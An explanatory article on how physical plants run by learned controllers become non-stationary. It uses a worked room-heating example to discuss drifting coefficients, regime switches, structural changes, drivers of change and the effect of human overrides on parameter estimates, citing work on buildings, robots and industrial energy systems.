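# Characterising non-stationarity in physical systems run by learned controllers

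## What makes a physical system non-stationary for a learned controller?

A control system keeps a physical process near a desired condition by repeatedly measuring it and acting on it. Engineers call the process, together with its actuators and sensors, a plant. Cooling installations, robot arms and district heating networks are all plants. The controller is the device or program that turns measurements into actions. A learned controller gets its rule for choosing actions from data or from trial and error, and it may or may not keep learning once in use. A plant is non-stationary when the rules that govern it change while the controller is running it, so what the controller learned earlier may no longer hold.

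Learned controllers of this kind already run real equipment, but only for short periods so far. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis et al., 2025) reports a month-long test in which a learned controller adjusted the thermostat of a heat pump in an occupied Indiana house. After correcting for weather, the controller used 20.9% less heating energy than a constant setting (95% confidence interval: 2.6 to 38.3%), and the occupants reported discomfort three times. According to the paper, all earlier published tests of reinforcement learning in homes totalled 43 days.

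Reinforcement learning and control theory both study such systems but use different words for the same things. Reinforcement learning is the study of how to learn good actions from trial and reward, and its terms "agent" and "environment" correspond to the control engineer's "controller" and "plant". *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Process Control* (2020) explains this correspondence for beginners, and *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) compares the two vocabularies. In both fields, the state is the set of variables that describes the plant at one moment, and an action is whatever the controller can do to the plant. The transition dynamics describe how the state and action lead to the next state. Reinforcement learning represents them as a probability distribution over next states, while control theory uses a fixed function plus a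 disturbance. A policy is the controller's rule for choosing actions.

A reading is the sensors' output, which can omit much of the state. The controller in *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) receives the air temperature, the power consumption and the weather, but not the building's full thermal state. The reward is a number that scores each step, usually a cost with the sign reversed. *Integrating process design and control using reinforcement learning* (2021) suggests the negative squared error for holding a set point, so the best possible score is zero. Real rewards mix several aims. The HVAC controller's reward combines electricity cost, comfort and a penalty for driving the actuator to its limits.

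### A room with five-minute steps

A single room is enough to illustrate most of what follows. Every five minutes its temperature changes according to

x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t) + d(t) + w(t)

and the thermometer reports

y(t) = x(t) + s + v(t).

| Symbol | Meaning | Value before any change |
|---|---|---|
| x | deviation from the set temperature (the state) | varies |
| u | heating (positive) or cooling (negative) input (the action) | the controller's choice |
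| y | thermometer reading | varies |
| a | share of a deviation that survives one step | 0.9 |
| b | actuator effectiveness | 1 |
| d | heat load | 0 |
| s | sensor bias | 0 |
| w, v | random noise in the room and in the sensor | w has standard deviation 1 where noise matters; v is 0 unless stated |

The heat load d includes everything that warms or cools the room apart from the controller. In the building model of *Online Optimization for Controlling HVAC Systems* (2026), the disturbances are outdoor temperature, occupancy and sunlight. Because x is measured from the set temperature, a cold day appears as a negative d.

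The form of the equation comes from ordinary heat-flow physics. *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house* (Pergantis, Priyadarshan and colleagues, 2024) models a house as one store of heat with capacity C, leaking through a resistance R. Solving that model exactly over a step Δt gives a = exp(−Δt/RC), and fitting it to 30 days of hourly data gave a = 0.8 per hour. The room's value of 0.9 per five minutes corresponds to a time constant RC of about 47 minutes, against roughly four and a half hours for the house. The room is therefore light and quick to respond, but still ordinary, since *Analyzing Occupancy-Driven Thermal Dynamics in Smart Buildings* (2019) puts the time constants of building zones between tens of minutes and hours. Setting the noise to 1 only fixes the unit of temperature. The fitted house model missed the next hour's temperature by 0.41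 °C on typical validation data, so one unit in the room is some fraction of a degree.

In the room example, each coefficient can change alone, which simplifies the arithmetic. In the house equation, the resistance R appears in a and also scales the effect of every kilowatt of heat, so a draughty window would change several coefficients at once.

Suppose a controller now regulates the room, the thermometer is perfect, and the reward for each step is minus the square of the resulting deviation. The best action cancels everything predictable, u = −(0.9x + d)/b, which leaves only noise and an average reward of −1. A controller that learned while d was 0 will use u = −0.9x. If people and computers then fill the room and d rises to 2, the same rule leaves a deviation of 2 plus noise after every step, and the average reward falls to −5. The controller hasn't broken, but its rule is still fitted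 to the old heat load.

### A change in the generating rules

A system is non-stationary if the rules that generate its states, readings, executed actions or rewards change during operation. For the room, this means a change in a, b, d or s, in the spread of either noise, or in the reward formula.

Recent papers formalise this idea in several ways that agree on the essentials. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) attaches a time index to every part of the decision problem, including the transition rule, the reward and the observation function. Under this definition, the problem is non-stationary when at least one part that matters for decisions differs between two times. *NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a simulation toolkit for changing environments, uses one function to give the probability of the next state for given parameters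 θ and another to change θ over time, separately from the agent's decision-making. In the room example, θ would contain a, b and d.

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) gives the most useful test. It compares the joint distribution of state, reading, action, next state and reward before and after a suspected change, with the same controller parameters. If the distributions differ, at least one of the functions that generate the starting state, reading, executed action, next state or reward must have changed.

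The word "stationary" can cause confusion because it has different meanings in statistics and reinforcement learning, as *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) points out. In statistics, a series is stationary when the distribution of any stretch of it stays the same under a shift in time. In reinforcement learning, the term means that the environment is fixed, so any given policy's performance is constant. A room warming up on a Monday morning is non-stationary in the statistical sense but may be stationary in the reinforcement learning sense, which is the one that matters for a controller.

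### Three look-alikes

The warming room is the simplest example of a state that changes under fixed rules, which can look like non-stationarity but isn't. Suppose the room starts 5 units too warm, the heating and cooling are off, and we ignore the noise. The deviation falls to 4.5, then 4.05, and after an hour it is 1.4, while a stays at 0.9 throughout. If better insulation had raised a to 0.95, the deviation after an hour would be 2.7. The room cools in both cases, but only the second involves a new rule. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of obstacles that move one cell per step. A robot among them faces a different scene at every moment, but no shift occurs until the obstacles follow a different rule, such as moving randomly or moving two cells per step. Distinguishing a changed rule from a changing state requires comparing what follows from the same state and action at two different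 times.

Training conditions can also differ from conditions in use. A designer might train a controller on a simulated room with a = 0.9 and install it in a real one where a has always been 0.95. The controller will be wrong from its first step, and just as wrong a year later. Wibowo and colleagues class this as out-of-distribution generalisation and reserve non-stationarity for changes during ongoing interaction, while allowing that both can occur together. The distinction matters in practice because a controller that learns in use can correct a fixed mismatch once, but has to keep tracking a changing plant. A hidden property that never changes counts as a fixed mismatch, however little is known about it. Li (2026), in *Poincaré Meets Bellman*, notes that a system with a persistent hidden component can keep the same law throughout, even though no single run samples all the possibilities.

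It can be hard to tell whether a real system is non-stationary or just differs from its training data. In the building studied in *Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a learned controller kept cooling on a February day although the air had not reached its upper limit. The researchers traced the fault to changed thermal dynamics that were missing from the training data, which under-represented the heat generated in the space. They retrained the controller on data from after 15 January 2025, but the new version shut the cooling off when the room was too warm. Retraining on the full history brought the temperature close to the limit. The building was non-stationary if the heat generation changed after the controller took over, whereas an earlier change would make this a mismatch between training and use.

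The third look-alike comes from the controller. Let the room's controller use the rule u = −kx, and let k rise through learning from 0 to 0.9. At k = 0 the noise accumulates and the temperature has a standard deviation of about 2.3. At k = 0.9 the standard deviation is 1. An alarm that monitored only the temperature might well go off, although a, b and d have not changed. This is why Wibowo and colleagues compare distributions at given controller parameters. The month in the Indiana house provides a plausible real example. The controller kept the house cooler particularly during an initial adaptation phase, and a shift in indoor temperature after that phase need not mean that the house had changed. Learning also changes quantities inside the algorithm, such as the target values that many methods recompute from their own latest estimates. Chandak and colleagues describe these as artefacts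 of the learning algorithm in an environment that stays the same. Learning does change the plant if the new actions physically alter it, for example when a controller learns to switch a compressor more often and wears it out.

### Can a larger state absorb the change?

There is a serious objection to the whole definition. Take whatever is changing, add it to the state, and the enlarged system has fixed rules again. If the heat load d wanders, make the state the pair (x, d) and write a second equation beside the first:

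d(t+1) = d(t) + a random step with fixed probabilities.

Nothing about this pair of equations changes over time. In *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020) state more generally that any decision process whose transitions and rewards depend on time becomes stationary if time is added to the state as a variable the controller does not observe. This makes it a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model in which fixed rules govern a state that the controller sees only in part. Chandak and colleagues likewise accept that any source of non-stationarity can be represented as part of an unobserved state. On this view, the physics never changes, and a system is called non-stationary because the controller cannot observe part of its state.

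The objection is mathematically correct. Khetarpal and colleagues treat the two views as complementary descriptions of one problem, which seems right. But the enlargement helps a controller only if the controller can infer the added quantity from its readings and has a usable model of how that quantity evolves, and either condition may not hold.

Take inference first. Control engineers have long added constant unknown disturbances to their models, and they know exactly when the readings suffice to recover them. For a linear plant with n_x state variables and n_d added disturbances, *Model-plant mismatch learning offset-free model predictive control* (2020) gives the condition, provided that the readings already determine the original state:

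rank [ A − I, B_d ; C, C_d ] = n_x + n_d

Here A is the matrix that replaces the 0.9 in the room example, C is the matrix that replaces the 1 multiplying x in the reading, and I is the identity matrix. B_d maps the disturbance into the state, and C_d maps it into the reading. The rank is the number of linearly independent rows.

For the room with an unknown constant heat load, the matrix has rows (−0.1, 1) and (1, 0). Its rank is 2, as required for one state and one disturbance, so the readings determine d. With an unknown sensor bias instead, the rows are (−0.1, 0) and (1, 1), and the rank is again 2. With both unknown, the condition requires rank 3, but the matrix has only two rows. In general, the readings cannot determine more added disturbances than the plant has measured outputs, and the room has only one thermometer.

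A second room could be 1 unit warmer than the first, with a thermometer that reads 1 unit lower at any given temperature and a heat load that is 0.1 higher. The higher heat load exactly replaces the additional 0.1 unit that the warmer room loses in each step, so the two rooms give the same readings under every possible sequence of heating and cooling. Enlarging the state to (x, d, s) therefore produces a correct stationary model, but nobody can determine its state from the readings.

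Even one added quantity can be too many to estimate. If a were 1, meaning the room never lost heat, the rows for an unknown sensor bias would be (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the rank would drop to 1. *Offset-Free Data-Driven Predictive Control* (2026) has to exclude plants like this, which accumulate their inputs without loss, because a constant offset in the readings can't be distinguished from the plant's accumulated state.

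Noise also makes the heat load d harder to estimate. Each time step gives an estimate, x(t+1) − 0.9x(t) − bu(t), whose error has standard deviation 1. Averaging 25 estimates, which takes about two hours, cuts this to 0.2, but only if d stays constant over that time. How much averaging is safe depends on how d changes, which is why the second requirement matters. If d took an unrelated value at every step, even a perfect estimate of the last value would not help predict the next. Khetarpal and colleagues observe that an arbitrarily changing environment gives no consistent signal to learn from, and modelling the change as a hidden state does not provide one.

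Adding the clock to the state is a sensible way round the inference problem when the system changes in a repeating pattern. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as a common method and notes that its memory requirement grows linearly with the number of time steps covered. For the room, a year of five-minute steps has 105,120 time indices, and the controller would have to learn what to do at each one from a single visit. If the heat load repeats every day, 288 indices are enough, and the controller meets each of them daily. Chandak and colleagues raise the same difficulty about treating a plant's whole life as one long stationary process, because standard methods for that setting assume that every state can recur, and past years do not.

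Both requirements can be met in practice, at least for some quantities. Pergantis and colleagues ran their fitted house equation backwards to recover the heat that people, appliances and the sun had contributed in each past hour, then trained a model to predict it from the weather and the time. In winter field tests, the resulting controller cut daily heating energy by 19% (95% confidence interval: 13 to 24%). The house's own coefficients stayed fixed at their trained values, so the controller could not have adjusted to a change in them. *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* takes a looser approach. It trains a controller on many randomly varied buildings and gives it a memory of past interaction, from which the controller is meant to infer the hidden dynamics of whatever building it is in.

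Whether a plant is non-stationary therefore depends on what its controller's state already covers. A daily cycle in the heat load is a recurring change for a controller that works from x alone, but not for one that also has a clock and has learned the cycle. In the room, the state is only x, so any change in a, b, d or s counts as non-stationarity.

Run and Ding organise their survey around what changes, how the change unfolds and how observable it is, and the same descriptions suit a physical plant. The source of a change is the rule that changed and whatever changed it. Its temporal profile is its size, duration, frequency and recurrence. Its observability is how far the controller or its operators can tell, from the readings or from an outside notice, that the change has happened and what the new values are.

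## What changes: parameters, regimes or structure?

Describing a change starts with naming the rule that changed. Wibowo and colleagues split one step of interaction into five parts, each with its own generating rule. In the room's letters, with x′ for the next temperature and r for the reward, the split is

p(x, y, u, x′, r) = p(x) · p(y | x) · p(u | x, y) · p(x′ | x, u) · p(r | x, u, x′)

The factors follow the order of events. The room has a temperature, the thermometer produces a reading, the controller acts, the room reaches its next temperature, and a reward follows. Under the general rules of probability, the last two factors would also include the reading y. Wibowo and colleagues drop it because the next state depends only on the present state and the action. For example, heat warms the air regardless of what the thermometer shows.

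| Part | In the room | A change in it |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | temperature when the controller takes over | restarts happen after cold weekends instead of mild ones |
| Observation | sensor bias s, spread of v | someone moves the thermometer next to a window |
| Executed action | the step from the controller's rule to u | new hardware rounds u to whole units |
| Transition | a, b, d, spread of w | the heating loses power |
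| Reward | minus the squared deviation | the operator adds the cost of energy |

The initial state is a separate factor only at a reset, because at every later step x is the previous step's x′. The first row therefore hardly applies to a room that runs for years without a restart.

The actuator effectiveness b is harder to classify, since a weak actuator seems to belong with the executed action. Wibowo and colleagues define the action as the controller's output, so they count noise added after that output as a change in the transition. By the same reasoning, b belongs to the transition. If the building's log recorded the heat delivered instead of the heat ordered, the same weak actuator would show up in the executed action. An evaluator therefore has to state which of the two signals counts as the action. Separating the parts is useful because learning methods respond differently depending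 on which part changes, as Wibowo and colleagues found in a simple grid simulation.

We can know which part changed without knowing how much the new rule differs from the old one. The coefficients can change, the plant can enter another regime, or the old form of the equation can stop fitting.

### Drifting coefficients

In parametric drift, the equations keep their form but their coefficients change. For example, if deposits build up in the room's heat exchanger, each unit of heating or cooling has less effect, and b might fall from 1 to 0.6. The old rule u = −0.9x then leaves 0.36 of every deviation for the next step. With no heat load, the average reward falls only from −1 to −1.15. On a day when d is 2 and the controller has the correct value of d, the rule u = −(0.9x + 2) delivers 60% of the intended cooling. The room settles 1.25 units too warm, and the average reward is −2.7. A controller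 with an up-to-date estimate of b would get an average reward of −1 on both days, as long as the actuator had enough power.

The usual formal model for a plant with unknown coefficients is the hidden-parameter Markov decision process, which Doshi-Velez and Konidaris introduced in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (2013). Its transition rule is T(s′ | s, a, θ), where s is the state, a is the action and θ is a short list of numbers that the controller cannot observe. For any fixed θ, the model is an ordinary Markov decision process. In their example, a player who has swung several bats of different lengths and weights needs only a few swings to get used to a new one.

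They tested the idea on a simulated cart that balances a pole, varying the pole's mass and length. The model first learned from seven combinations of mass and length, then received 50 data points from each new pole. In predicting the pole's angular acceleration, a model trained on the 50 points alone had about 15 times its squared error, and a model trained on pooled data from all the poles had about six times. The pooled model predicted the cart's velocity equally well, so the hidden parameter helps only with the quantities it affects.

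Doshi-Velez and Konidaris's original model is a poor match for a fouling heat exchanger because they hold θ fixed throughout each task and let the controller know when a new task begins. Those assumptions would suit a heat pump replacement recorded in the maintenance log. Xie, Harrison and Finn (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity*, came closer to drift by letting the parameters change between episodes according to a rule, p(θ_next | θ_now), although they still hold them fixed within each episode. Their controller learns this rule and acts on the parameters it predicts for the coming episode.

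A building's operation isn't divided into episodes, so its coefficients may change at any time step. In *Structure Learning-Based Task Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Woo, Yoo and Yoo (2022) let the hidden variable change at every step. In simulations of a navigation task and of a legged robot whose body weight varied continuously, their method obtained on average 46.4% more reward than Xie and colleagues' method. They attribute the difference to the other method's assumption that change happens only between episodes. But their method also protects earlier learning, which the other does not do in the same way, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the assumption.

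To track drift, the controller keeps re-estimating the coefficients and gives old data less weight. Without this tracking, even slow drift can end in failure. Chin, Majidi and Gupta (2024) give an example in *Modular Parallel Manipulator for Long-Term Soft Robotic Data Collection*, where a soft foam manipulator repeated a simple pushing task with fixed commands until sunlight had aged the foam so much that the commands no longer worked.

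### Switching between regimes

Other plants move between a limited number of distinct conditions. In *An Environment Model for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Yeung and Zhang give the example of lifts in an office building, which work in a morning rush, an evening rush or a quiet period. Their hidden-mode Markov decision process consists of several ordinary decision processes, called modes, with the same states and actions. The plant is always in exactly one mode, but the controller sees only the state. At each step, the plant moves from mode m to mode n with a fixed probability.

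This model is a special case of the partially observable decision process whose hidden state is the pair of mode and state, but it is much easier to learn. With M modes, N states and K actions, it has N²MK + M² probabilities, compared with M²N²K for the general model. Choi and colleagues tested it on a road with one blocked lane and two traffic lights. This problem had 8 states, 2 actions and 3 traffic modes, so the model had 393 probabilities instead of 1,152, and it improved faster than the general model as data accumulated.

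Chandak and colleagues point out that a hidden parameter can be continuous, whereas hidden modes allow only a few distinct processes. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) notes another limitation of hidden modes, which is that the designer has to fix their number from the start.

Control engineers use a similar model, the Markov jump linear system. Persiani, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Control of Markov Jump Linear Systems with Uncertain Lumpable Cluster Observations*, write it as

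x(k+1) = A_θ x(k) + B_θ u(k),

where θ is now the number of the current mode. *MASTO* (2026), a method for planning trajectories when an engine may miss a thrust, adds a constant c_θ for each mode. The room needs that constant. When it is empty, A = 0.9, B = 1 and c = 0, and when it is full of people and computers, c = 2. A table of transition probabilities p_ij completes the model, giving the chance of moving from mode i to mode j in one step.

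These probabilities also determine how long a regime lasts, its dwell time. If the plant leaves a regime with probability p at every step, the average dwell time is 1/p steps. For an average working day of eight hours, or 96 five-minute steps, p would be 1/96. But then 12% of working days would end within the first hour and 13% would run past sixteen hours. The model doesn't match real office hours because the chance of a switch in a Markov chain never depends on how long the regime has already lasted.

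*Stability Optimization of Positive Semi-Markov Jump Linear Systems via Convex Optimization* (2019) describes the standard remedy, a semi-Markov model, which allows any distribution of dwell times. *Stability Analysis of Continuous-Time Switched Systems with a Random Switching Signal* (2013) uses a fixed period in which no switch can happen, followed by a period of random length. Seven fixed hours followed by a random wait of about an hour would describe the office much better. A minimum dwell time also matters for safety, because switching can destabilise a plant even if every regime is stable by itself. *Switched Systems as Hybrid Programs* (2021) notes that waiting long enough between switches can stabilise some systems.

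When regimes are hidden, a more basic question is whether a controller can keep the plant stable at all. Guo (2026), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Adaptive Stabilizability*, proves that in continuous time, whenever a controller that observes the regime can keep the average squared deviation bounded, so can one that doesn't. The proof requires that the controller is given the equations of every regime and the switching rates, observes the state continuously and exactly, and can in principle use the state's path to tell the regimes apart.

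The result fails in discrete time, as Guo reports from earlier work. For example, suppose a plant follows x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) ± u(t), with a coin toss choosing the sign at every step. If the controller is given the sign before it acts, it can remove the deviation in one step. Otherwise, the expected square of the next deviation is 1.44x² + u², and no choice of u brings that below 1.44x², so the mean squared deviation grows without limit. Learned controllers usually act at fixed intervals, so the discrete case applies to them. Real regimes rarely change at every step, though, and Guo cites a proof that adaptive control can stabilise a plant with hidden regimes if they switch slowly enough.

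What triggers the switch matters too. *Stability of bimodal planar linear switched systems* (2021) distinguishes between switches that happen when the state enters a certain region and switches that follow a signal in time. *Max-algebraic hybrid automata* (2021) also has a class for switches triggered by discrete events.

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes the ETA Research Factory, a test factory in Darmstadt whose heating network has both an external switch and a state-triggered one. Two gas-fired combined heat and power units, a gas boiler and a storage tank supply the factory, and a second tank serves as a passive buffer. The external switch is between a production mode, which needs water at 70 °C, and a building mode, which needs 55 °C. The learned controller has no influence on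 which mode is active. The state-triggered switch occurs when the buffer's temperature leaves its permitted range, which is 45 to 85 °C in production mode. A conventional controller then takes over until the temperature is back within that range.

Like the daily cycle in the heat load, a switch with a fixed threshold counts as non-stationarity only for a controller whose state omits the quantity that triggers it. The controller at the ETA Research Factory receives both the production mode and the storage temperatures, so neither switch is hidden from it. It can also influence the temperature-triggered switch by keeping the buffer away from its limits. Choi and colleagues assume that modes change independently of the controller, and suggest replacing the Markov chain with a decision process when the controller affects those changes.

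When old regimes return, the controller can reuse what it learned about them. Ordinary online learning keeps no such memory and, as Choi and colleagues observe, must start again even if the plant reverts to conditions it has already learned. In the room, estimating an unknown heat load to within 0.2 took 25 steps. If the controller has a list of the possible loads, 0 and 2, four steps are enough to pick the right one 98% of the time. This works only if the list is complete. If the load rises to 5 and the controller picks 2 as the nearest entry, the room stays 3 units too warm and the average reward is −10.

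### When the old equation no longer fits

A structural change is one that the old form of model cannot represent with any coefficient values. It usually adds or removes a variable. Installing a heat store adds its temperature, and a robot that loses a limb loses joints and points of contact. A new pricing scheme can also add a variable to the reward. A higher price per kilowatt-hour changes only a coefficient, but if the utility starts charging for the highest peak of the month, the reward depends on the highest peak so far, which the controller then needs as an input.

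Chin and colleagues ran a robot that turned a knob with soft fingers. It completed one run of 65,536 steps in 3.76 days, but during the next run a finger broke at a hinge and came out of its housing. The repair was quick and restored the robot's original structure, but a new finger is unlikely to bend exactly like a worn one, so a smaller parametric change probably remains after this kind of repair.

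An added heat store is simple enough to work through. Suppose the owners of the room install a water tank with ten times its heat capacity, and let z be the tank's deviation from the set temperature. Heat flows between tank and air in proportion to the difference between them, so that without noise or a heat load

x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + 0.1z(t) + u(t)
z(t+1) = 0.01x(t) + 0.99z(t)

After a long warm spell the air and the tank are both at 5, and the heating and cooling go off. In the first step x falls to 4.5, as it did before the tank was added, because no heat flows between two bodies at the same temperature. Then the air becomes cooler than the tank, and the tank warms it. After an hour x is 2.6 instead of 1.4, and after twelve hours it is still 1.3. The share of the deviation that remains after one step has risen from 0.9 to 0.995.

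Fitting the old equation, x(t+1) = âx(t), to the first 24 hours gives a best value of 0.983 for â, but the predictions are poor and their errors follow a pattern. All twelve predictions in the first hour are too warm, and all 276 in the remaining 23 hours are too cool. The correlation between successive errors is about 0.8. If the owners had instead improved the insulation and raised a to 0.95, the fit would have returned 0.95 and left no errors. For the room with the tank, a model with one more past temperature, x(t+1) = 1.79x(t) − 0.791x(t−1), reproduces the whole day exactly.

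After a suspected change, an engineer can test whether only the parameters changed by refitting the old form of model to new data and examining the remaining errors. If the errors are as small as before and show no pattern over time, the change was parametric as far as that model is concerned. If a pattern remains after refitting, the model probably lacks a variable or a term.

The test can detect the new part only when that part is active in the data. If the heating is off and only noise moves the room's temperature, hardly any heat enters or leaves the tank, and the correlation between successive errors is −0.006. A month of five-minute readings is too little data to distinguish that from zero, so the engineer would conclude that a had merely fallen to 0.81.

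Ongoing drift can also leave a pattern, because a single fitted value has to represent a coefficient that was changing throughout the data. Fitting shorter stretches can help, but in the room with the tank it would show â climbing from 0.9 to 0.995 after every warm spell, which could be mistaken for repeated improvements to the insulation. A coefficient that changes in the same way each time the plant goes through the same history suggests that the model is missing a state variable. Chin and colleagues distinguish this history dependence from ageing in soft materials, whose response to a force depends on how they have recently been loaded. A model can account for the history dependence by using several past steps as input, but it has to adapt to account for ageing.

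Industrial plants undergo both parametric and structural change. Lademann and colleagues write that industrial energy systems change continuously, citing gradual loss of efficiency in energy converters, additional components and changed energy pricing models. The loss of efficiency is parametric drift, and the additional components are structural change. A changed pricing model can be either, depending on whether the new tariff uses quantities that the old reward already contained. Lademann and colleagues warn that such changes may require repeatedly adapting the simulation model and retraining the controller, usually with a new search for the training settings. This redesign requires engineers as well as data.

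The controller at the ETA Research Factory performed worse on the real plant than in simulation, although no change of this kind was reported. In simulation it ran the network for 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour of energy, against 8.8 for the conventional controller. In three days on the real plant it cost 8.6 cents against 8.3, and its measure of shortfall in supply temperature was 3.5 K against 1.1 K. Lademann and colleagues attribute this to differences between simulation and plant, so it is a fixed mismatch rather than non-stationarity. During calibration, several coefficients ended up at the edge of their allowed range, which they read as a sign of model mismatch or measurement errors. The same warning sign applies when a model is refitted after a change, because a coefficient pushed to an implausible value may be making up for something the model leaves out.

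### A stuck valve

Whether a change counts as parametric, a regime switch or structural depends on the model as much as on the plant. Suppose the room's heating valve jams and delivers 2 units of heat at every step, whatever the controller orders. The room's equation can represent this with b = 0 and d = 2, so the change is parametric. The jump linear system of Persiani and colleagues has no constant term, so it cannot describe heat that keeps coming when x and u are both zero, and for that model the change is structural. *MASTO* includes a constant, so it can represent the jammed valve as another regime, with B = 0 and c = 2, provided that someone has included that regime in the list.

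A flexible model makes more changes look parametric. Naug, Quiñones-Grueiro and Biswas (2020), in *A Relearning Approach to Reinforcement Learning for control of Smart Buildings*, list stuck valves and failed pumps among the reasons a large building's behaviour changes. Their method refits a neural network model of the building to recent data and retrains the controller on the updated model. They assume that changes are far enough apart for this to finish before the next one. Since the network is not tied to a fixed physical equation, new weights might represent a stuck valve as easily as a fouled heat exchanger.

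Structural changes still differ from parameter changes, because no weights can make up for a missing variable. If the owners add a boiler, a controller without an output for the boiler cannot operate it, however long it trains. If a new heat store has no sensor, the network can infer the store's temperature only from a long enough record of past readings.

Even when a change is parametric, tracking the parameter may not be enough. The best action in the room was u = −(0.9x + d)/b, which is undefined when b = 0. Even a controller that correctly estimates b = 0 cannot cool the room with this valve, because its commands to the valve have no effect. With 2 units of heat arriving at every step, the room settles about 20 units too warm and stays there until someone repairs the valve or provides another way to cool it.

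## Who or what causes the change?

People cause some changes to a plant, such as when they repair a jammed valve. Weather causes others, and a controller can cause changes of its own by wearing out the equipment. Khetarpal and colleagues call these causes drivers. A passive driver is independent of the controller's actions, an active driver depends on them, and a hybrid driver combines both.

Let z be whatever changes, such as the current regime or the value of b. Under a passive driver, the probability of each next value is p(z′ | z), which depends only on the present value. Under an active driver, it is p(z′ | x, u, z), which also depends on the state x and the action u.

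For the room, weather is a passive driver, because a hot spell raises the heat load d whether or not the cooling is running. The controller can only adapt to it. Wear from use is an active driver, because the controller's actions affect how fast the actuator wears. Suppose every unit of heating or cooling wears the actuator by the same small amount. The rule u = −0.9x delivers 0.72 units per step on average, with an average reward of −1. The gentler rule u = −0.5x delivers 0.44 units, with an average reward of −1.19. If a year of u = −0.9x reduced b from 1 to 0.6, a year of u = −0.5x would reduce it to about 0.76.

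Both kinds of driver can act on the same coefficient. A heat exchanger clogs partly because the controller runs it and partly because the water carries minerals, so its loss of effectiveness has a hybrid driver. Khetarpal and colleagues think hybrid change is the most representative of many real applications, yet a clear majority of experiments in their field assume passive change.

Operating data can be misleading about what causes a change. In hot weather the heat load d rises and the controller cools harder, so the two increase together even though the controller does not affect the weather. If deposits also build up faster in hot weather, b will fall in the weeks when the controller works hardest, just as it would if use were causing wear. To tell these causes apart, an engineer has to vary the controller's actions under similar weather and see whether b still falls at the same rate.

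The cause of the change also determines which tests make sense. An evaluator can record a summer's heat load and replay it to any number of controllers, because the weather would have been the same for all of them. Replaying a record of valve wear is a mistake, because the wear reflects how a different controller used the valve.

### Interventions by people

The table lists the main ways people change a plant from outside the controller. In it, u is the input the room receives. If u is instead the controller's command, overrides, input limits and changes to the output interface all count as changes in the transition.

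| Intervention | In the room | Part altered | Do people act in response to the controller? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | cleaning returns b from 0.6 to 1 | transition | only if the controller's use of the equipment brought the repair forward |
| Recalibration | a technician removes the sensor bias s | observation | rarely |
| Override | an operator switches the cooling off | executed action | often |
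| New limit | the input may not exceed 2 units | executed action | sometimes |
| New goal | the set temperature rises, or energy cost joins the reward | reward | sometimes |
| Software or interface | an update delays commands or changes a sensor's units | executed action or observation | sometimes |
| Changed use | more people raise d | transition | sometimes |

A software change can alter the plant even when the machinery stays the same. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several places where a learned controller can attach to a building. For example, it can move the valves directly, or it can choose set points and leave a conventional feedback loop to reach them. In the second case, the loop is part of the plant that the learned controller acts on, so a technician who retunes the loop changes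 the transition dynamics.

An occupant who turns up a thermostat overrides the controller's action if the controller chooses the setting itself, as in the Indiana house. If the controller's job is instead to hold whatever temperature the occupants choose, the new setting is a new goal.

Much of this behaviour responds to the conditions that the controller creates. *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* (Kane and Sharma, 2019) studied records from 27,764 smart thermostats, concentrating on single-person homes, and used the size of a manual change as a measure of discomfort. On average, occupants made a 2 °F change about 30 minutes after the previous change of setting, but an 8 °F change after only about 15 minutes. Manual changes peaked in mid-morning and in the evening, which suggests that daily routine also matters. More than half of the manual changes replaced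 a setting that the same person had made earlier, so a manual change isn't always a response to the automation.

*Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes* lists further reasons for an override, including a wrong prediction, a change in who is at home, distrust and the cost of heating. The 2026 overview warns that labelling overrides as inefficient without considering their context discards information needed to diagnose them. An occupant who turns the heating up because the controller let the room get cold is responding to the controller, whereas a baby coming to stay is an outside reason for the same override. *CityLearn v2* (2024), a simulator of buildings that share an electricity grid, includes overrides that respond to the controller by making their probability depend on the indoor temperature.

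Operators of larger plants often intervene because they have information that the controller lacks. *A Multi-step and Resilient Predictive Q-learning Algorithm for IoT with Human Operators* (Grammatopoulou, Kanellopoulos and colleagues, 2020) simulates this for the water supply of Arlington County, Virginia, using records of 1,816 leaks. The controller learns a route for the water through 119 neighbourhoods. Operators who suspect contamination in a neighbourhood can steer the controller away from it by adding their own term to the reward, which changes the goal, or by blocking an action. When they block an action, the controller receives a large penalty but no signal that anyone intervened. The simulation marked neighbourhoods as dangerous at random, so the operators' interventions had a passive driver in this case.

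### What overrides do to an estimate

Unrecorded overrides can make a healthy plant look faulty. Suppose operators set the room's input to zero in a randomly chosen 20% of steps, and the log keeps only the input that the controller commanded. Let m be 1 when a command goes through and 0 when it doesn't. The room then follows

x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + b m(t) u(t) + w(t).

Since m averages 0.8 and is unrelated to x, u and w, the expected next temperature is 0.9x + 0.8bu. A regression of the next temperature on the logged x and u therefore recovers 0.9 and 0.8b. The controller has to add random variation to its commands, because if u were always −0.9x, the regression couldn't separate the two coefficients. If b = 1, the estimated coefficient on u is 0.8, and an engineer might have the heat exchanger cleaned even though it is already clean.

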